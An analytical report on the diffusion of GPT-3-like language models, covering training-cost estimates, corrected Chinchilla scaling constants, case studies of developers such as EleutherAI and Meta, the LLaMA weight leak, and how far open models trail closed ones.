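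Cottier calls the model flawed because it is so simple. Utilization doesn't seem to rise linearly with experience. The formula leaves out how long a project takes, how many hours people work on it, and the different obstacles to setting up a company, a university group or an independent collective. He was 70% confident in the model's broad implications, to within a factor of two.

The multiplier *K* also helps interpret the costs that developers announce. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, assuming that its chips rented for $2 an hour. This is less than half of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final run, although DeepSeek-V3 used about ten times the FLOP. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. Cottier and colleagues put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, which would bring DeepSeek-V3 to roughly $7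 million to $22 million. They based that range mainly on GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure, so it may not fit DeepSeek. Neither end of the range includes staff costs or the full price of the hardware.

### How much a better recipe would save

The budget model keeps *Q* fixed at GPT-3's level, but algorithmic insights can reduce it. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published new scaling laws along with a model called Chinchilla. They had found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier used one of their formulas to work out the cheapest way to match GPT-3:

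$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens (word fragments). The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows.

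For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00. The model's limited size adds only 0.06, while the limited text adds 0.25. OpenAI could therefore have reached the same loss with less compute by training a smaller model on more text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so the least compute is needed when adding 1% to the model's size reduces the loss as much as adding 1% to the text. Cottier found this point at 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes 1.05E23 FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used.

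The formula was inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted it to 240 of DeepMind's data points, which they recovered from a figure in its paper. They found that DeepMind had rounded the published constants too much, and that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the second problem. Repeating Cottier's calculation with the better constants gives a much smaller saving.

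| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, rounded (Cottier's choice) | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05E23 | 3.0 times |
| DeepMind's, unrounded | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.3E23 | 2.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.9E23 | 1.6 times |

The last row is the most believable because it implies 19 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas Cottier's result implies 78. The estimate is still rough because the largest models in DeepMind's data had about 16 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. The constants also describe models trained on DeepMind's text, and two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do.

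The correction weakens some of Cottier's conclusions. He estimated that the final training run for a GPT-3 equivalent would cost $0.29M on a developer's own chips or $0.96M on rented ones. With 1.9E23 FLOP, the estimates rise to about $0.5M and $1.8M. EleutherAI, his example of a group that could now build a GPT-3 equivalent, had already trained a 20-billion-parameter model with 9.3E22 FLOP. A 15-billion-parameter model would have been little harder to train, but a 41-billion-parameter model would be about twice the size and need about twice the compute. The group would at least need less text.

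Cottier guessed that a threefold saving would let about ten times as many organisations afford such a model, because many more organisations have small budgets than large ones. If the same pattern holds, a 1.6-fold saving would let only about three times as many afford it.

### Why leaders can stay ahead as costs fall

Once DeepMind had published its scaling laws, all developers could use them, rich or poor. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain the consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They define compute efficiency as the relationship between a developer's spending on training compute and the performance of the resulting model. It improves when chips do more per dollar and when algorithms need fewer operations.

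Each improvement has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more organisations can reach it. The "performance effect" is that everyone gets a better model for the same money. Cottier's sevenfold fall in cost can illustrate both. Meta could train a model of GPT-3's size for $1.7M, and a developer still willing to spend $12M could buy about seven times as much training.

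Pilz and colleagues imagine large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. The large investors discover a new ability first. The others acquire it later as it gets cheaper, but by then the large investors have something better. If one developer spends 100 times as much as another and both benefit equally from an improvement, the first still has 100 times as much compute as the second.

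That result assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and nobody uses a model they did not train. In practice, leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold each year, while chip performance per dollar improves by only 49%. Publishing a model's weights narrows the gap by immediately giving smaller actors that model's abilities.

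A lead is also worth less once a task has little room for improvement. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so spending more on that task brought little benefit and others could catch up. In algorithmic trading, by contrast, a slight advantage over competitors can be very profitable.

The two effects limit what control over compute can achieve. Pilz and colleagues think governments could watch the largest computing clusters to see who is training the most capable models. But the compute needed to reproduce any particular dangerous ability keeps falling and eventually becomes too small for such oversight to catch. They therefore want governments to use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences. Their model is more reassuring about Cottier's worry over the number of contenders for transformative AI, because cheaper training can give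 many more organisations last year's abilities without bringing any of them closer to the lead.

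## What the GPT-3 cases and later releases show

Cottier used case studies to find out which inputs held developers back. He studied nine models in depth, recording when each appeared, what it cost, who built it, what the developers released and what helped or hindered them. He also surveyed every other candidate he could find up to September 2022 and counted 13 GPT-3-like models in all. Besides papers and outside experts, he drew on information from developers of three of the nine models.

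Two of the nine, PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, did not meet his definition of GPT-3-like. Including them was sensible, because a study of successes alone would reveal little about what stops people. His other selection rules are more of a problem. He prioritized models that GPT-3 seemed to have influenced, so the cases can't show how often it influenced other developers. Because he relied on published work, he could also have missed secret government projects and theft.

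### How long the others took

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | about October 2019 | May 2020 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| HyperClova | Naver | about May 2021 | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 |

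Cottier was 90% confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. He says DeepMind took seven months, counting from GPT-3's announcement to the end of Gopher's training. But he also estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before announcing it, which puts DeepMind about 14 months behind OpenAI in having such a model. The public learned of Gopher a year after its training ended.

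The first declared replica of GPT-3, OPT-175B, came about 23 months after the original, though Cottier later doubted that it was good enough to count as one. Until then, incremental research was the only way anyone had obtained the weights of a GPT-3-like model, and none of the nine earlier developers had made theirs widely available. Cottier thinks open publication then became the main route. He estimated that about 1,000 researchers (90% interval 200 to 3,000) were eligible for OPT-175B's weights, whereas the core teams whose sizes he could determine had 73 people in total. He didn't know how many of the eligible researchers had received the weights, but was 80% confident that more than 73 had.

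Cottier was 85% confident that all the developers were companies that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or groups working with such a company. BLOOM is the clearest example of a partnership. The AI company Hugging Face led much of the work, volunteers from many institutions contributed, and French state agencies gave computing time worth about $3.4 million. Cottier found no university, independent group or government laboratory that had built such a model alone.

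### What held developers back, and what helped

Cottier ranks access to compute as the largest obstacle and expertise as the second. He mainly means the engineering skill to keep a large model training across many chips, since the main ideas were already in the GPT-3 paper. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told him that universities struggled to hire engineers with this skill because the work doesn't match what doctoral students are rewarded for.

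The evidence about compute is not always clear. PanGu-α processed only about 40 billion tokens in training, against GPT-3's 300 billion. Cottier gives roughly equal weight to three explanations: its developers ran out of money, ran out of time, or hit a technical fault they couldn't fix.

Cottier ranks publicity first among the things that helped diffusion, followed by sponsored compute and then free software for training large models. OpenAI had written the GPT-3 paper to avoid hype, and few people searched for the model in the six weeks after the paper appeared. Interest rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of the API posted examples of GPT-3 writing working computer code. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up language-model work at both DeepMind and Google by six months.

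Publicity seems a weak candidate for the most important factor. Cottier says he is very uncertain whether the hype strongly influenced any leading developer, and he couldn't separate its effect from the effects of the GPT-3 paper or inside knowledge. Google's case does at least show that attention matters. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that Google clearly had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

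The case for sponsored compute is stronger, because BigScience and EleutherAI could not have paid for their training runs themselves. But sponsorship only brought them close to the level the leading developers had reached in 2020.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier says EleutherAI failed to replicate GPT-3 because it could not get enough chips. A participant disputed this in an online comment, arguing that the group had the means but lacked the will. The group's own records give some support to both explanations.

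VentureBeat reported that EleutherAI did not expect Google's free chips to be enough to train a GPT-3-like model in under two years. The group announced its arrangement with CoreWeave on 2 January 2021, and Stella Biderman, one of its leading members, told the others that they had the "resources to train a GPT-3".

The chip shortage then delayed the hardware, and EleutherAI recounts that the project had halted by July 2021. When CoreWeave's cluster was nearly ready, the volunteers spent two weeks getting its network to work properly. The training run then crashed more than once because they forgot to clear the storage. They finished GPT-NeoX-20B in late January 2022. Training GPT-3 had taken more than three times as much compute, so a full replica would have needed many more chips or a much longer run.

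After that, the group was short of people. Several leaders left for jobs elsewhere, and most of the remaining active members worked on other organisations' projects. Connor Leahy started the company Conjecture partly because he found it hard to get volunteers to do boring work. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, also describe volunteers who lost interest or delivered their work late. The group also had less reason to keep training models. By the end of 2022, EleutherAI notes, the largest freely available language model was as big as GPT-3, and the group felt free to study models instead.

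Cottier is probably right about the period up to February 2022, and the participant's explanation fits the months afterwards better. It is less certain that more chips would have been enough. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, put the chance that the team had the necessary talent at 40–50%. Cottier puts the chance that the team would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough compute at 65% in one post and "more than 20%" in the next. His four inputs also leave out motivation, and a skilled team can decide that other work is more worthwhile.

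### How Megatron-LM helped others catch up

A developer can keep a model secret while other people publish most of what it takes to build a similar one. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". Tools, datasets, smaller models and research papers spread first, and each makes the large model easier for the next developer to build.

NVIDIA's Megatron-LM is his best example. OpenAI never released the software it had used to train GPT-3, so other developers had to work out for themselves how to divide such a large model among hundreds of chips. NVIDIA had published Megatron-LM in September 2019 to train a model based on GPT-2. In April 2021, its researchers and their collaborators published a method for training much larger models, along with code. The method divides the work in three ways:

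- In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different pieces of text.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic within one layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along.

The developers of Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM all built on this code. Black found it frustrating to extend but "really fast". EleutherAI added to the cascade by publishing the Pile, a large collection of text, and Meta later trained OPT-175B on part of it.

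Cottier scored each kind of artifact from one to five for how much it had sped up diffusion. Software tools got a five, the accumulation of published details a four, and smaller models and datasets a three each. These scores are his own judgement. Four developers used Megatron-LM, but that doesn't show how long they would have taken without it, and Google and DeepMind built PaLM and Gopher with other tools.

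Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner (90% interval one to six months), but Meta would have saved only two weeks (one to six weeks) on OPT-175B. He was also 90% confident that code published a year or more after a model would speed up the top developers' next releases by no more than a month. A cascade of this kind therefore helps newcomers much more than leaders.

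Published details can save money as well as time. Developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step of training. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's settings saved 8% (1% to 20%) of the compute needed to replicate it. EleutherAI based its own settings on OpenAI's because it couldn't afford to search for better ones.

### Would someone else have built GPT-3 anyway?

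Cottier's estimate that another actor would have needed six months to match GPT-3 without the published papers began as a different calculation. He first asked how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people would have expected, and combined three answers:

| Method | Months early | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| The upper end of that growth | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% |

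The weighted average is about 11 months. The first answer is an average of five projections, one of which put GPT-3 as much as 75 months early. Cottier excluded that projection when he calculated his margin of error but kept it in the average of the five. Excluding it there too would lower the weighted average to about nine months.

He then lowered his estimate to six months, partly because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and leading developers had taken a growing interest in such models since 2018. He widened the interval to between one and 18 months because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans. Other evidence was mixed. DeepMind was already scaling up its models before GPT-3 appeared, and a senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane how stressful it was to delay the paper when a rival might publish first. Yet no other developer announced a GPT-3-like model for a year.

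The six-month figure is ambiguous, but it makes more sense as a delay than as time counted from May 2020. As a delay, it means that DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher around June 2021 instead of December 2020 if it hadn't read about GPT-3. This also fits how Cottier got the number, which was from his guess about how much GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind and Google. Counting from May 2020 would mean that another developer would have matched GPT-3 by November without having read about it, but DeepMind, which had read about it, only finished Gopher in December.

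### How his forecasts turned out

Cottier estimated that about 100 more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 if money were the only barrier. He reduced this to 20 to allow for the shortage of talent. At least 12 new developers published the parameter and token counts of a dense model above his compute threshold.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
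| Bloomberg | BloombergGPT | 50 billion | 0.57 trillion | 1.7E23 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4E23 |
| MosaicML | MPT-30B | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8E23 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan 2-13B | 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2.0E23 |
| Kunlun | Skywork-13B | 13 billion | 3.2 trillion | 2.5E23 |
| 01.AI | Yi-34B | 34 billion | 3.1 trillion | 6.3E23 |
| XVERSE | XVERSE-65B | 65 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.0E24 |
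| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM 67B | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0E23 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3E24 |
| Reka AI | Reka Flash | 21 billion | 5 trillion | 6.3E23 |
| Stability AI | Stable LM 2 12B | 12 billion | 2 trillion | 1.4E23 |
| LLM360 | K2-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5E23 |

Other newcomers disclosed less but almost certainly qualify. The French company Mistral released a 123-billion-parameter model in July 2024, which would have passed the threshold after processing less than half as much text as GPT-3. Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection also belong on the list. That brings the total to 16, and a full search would find more, so 20 was a good forecast, though perhaps low. The figure of 100 was too high. By April 2024 Epoch AI had confirmed only 81 models of any kind above 1E23 FLOP, and many developers had more than one.

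He also correctly predicted, with 70% confidence, that the leading laboratories would publish less. The developers of all nine models in his case studies had described the models' architecture. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the architecture, size, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. Two months later, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. Both companies have since released the weights of some models, but not of their best ones.

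Cottier expected a reaction against this secrecy to continue for at least five years, with at least one developer able to keep up and willing to release its models. Meta did this at first, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba later did too. The forecast has held so far, though the five years run until the end of 2027.

Cottier's prediction that the incentive for theft would grow is harder to assess, because nobody can observe an incentive directly. In at least one serious case, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He took technical documents rather than a model, but Cottier's definition of theft also covers information. One conviction is not enough to show that such theft has become more common.

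### The LLaMA leak

Cottier found no leaks in the cases he studied. Less than three months after he published the sequence, a leak put a GPT-3-like model on the open internet. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan.

The leak shows how quickly controlled access can fail once many people hold a copy. As with OPT-175B, the arrangement depended on every recipient keeping to the terms. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers also leaked a model that the company had shared early.

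The leak also led to further diffusion. Within days, a programmer released software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Stanford researchers then fine-tuned the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. Their work didn't depend on the leak, but anyone with the leaked weights could copy their method.

LLaMA's results also confirmed that developers could match GPT-3 without reaching Cottier's compute threshold. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although training it took only about 7.8E22 FLOP.

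### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between closed and downloadable models has narrowed since GPT-3. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Cottier and other researchers at Epoch AI measured how long downloadable models took to match benchmark scores reached by the best closed models. The delay ranged from five to 22 months. In training compute, the largest downloadable models were about 15 months behind the largest closed ones.

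In October 2025, Epoch AI repeated the comparison using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and found an average delay of about three months. Most of the best Chinese models are open, and according to a related estimate from January 2026, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

These figures are not directly comparable, since the first study used separate benchmarks and the last compared countries. They probably also understate the lead of the top laboratories. They start from a closed model's release, but a laboratory may have had the model for months by then, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Benchmarks can also make an open model look better than it is, as they did with OPT-175B.

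Access to compute may now widen the gap again. Chinese developers had been using advanced NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres, which let them avoid US limits on importing the chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) that data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for such chips.

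The rule applies Cottier's idea of limiting diffusion through compute, but it covers rented chips as well as owned ones. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses this access entirely. This claim comes from unnamed sources, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. If the sources are right, people outside China who rely on Chinese open models will also wait longer for new releases.
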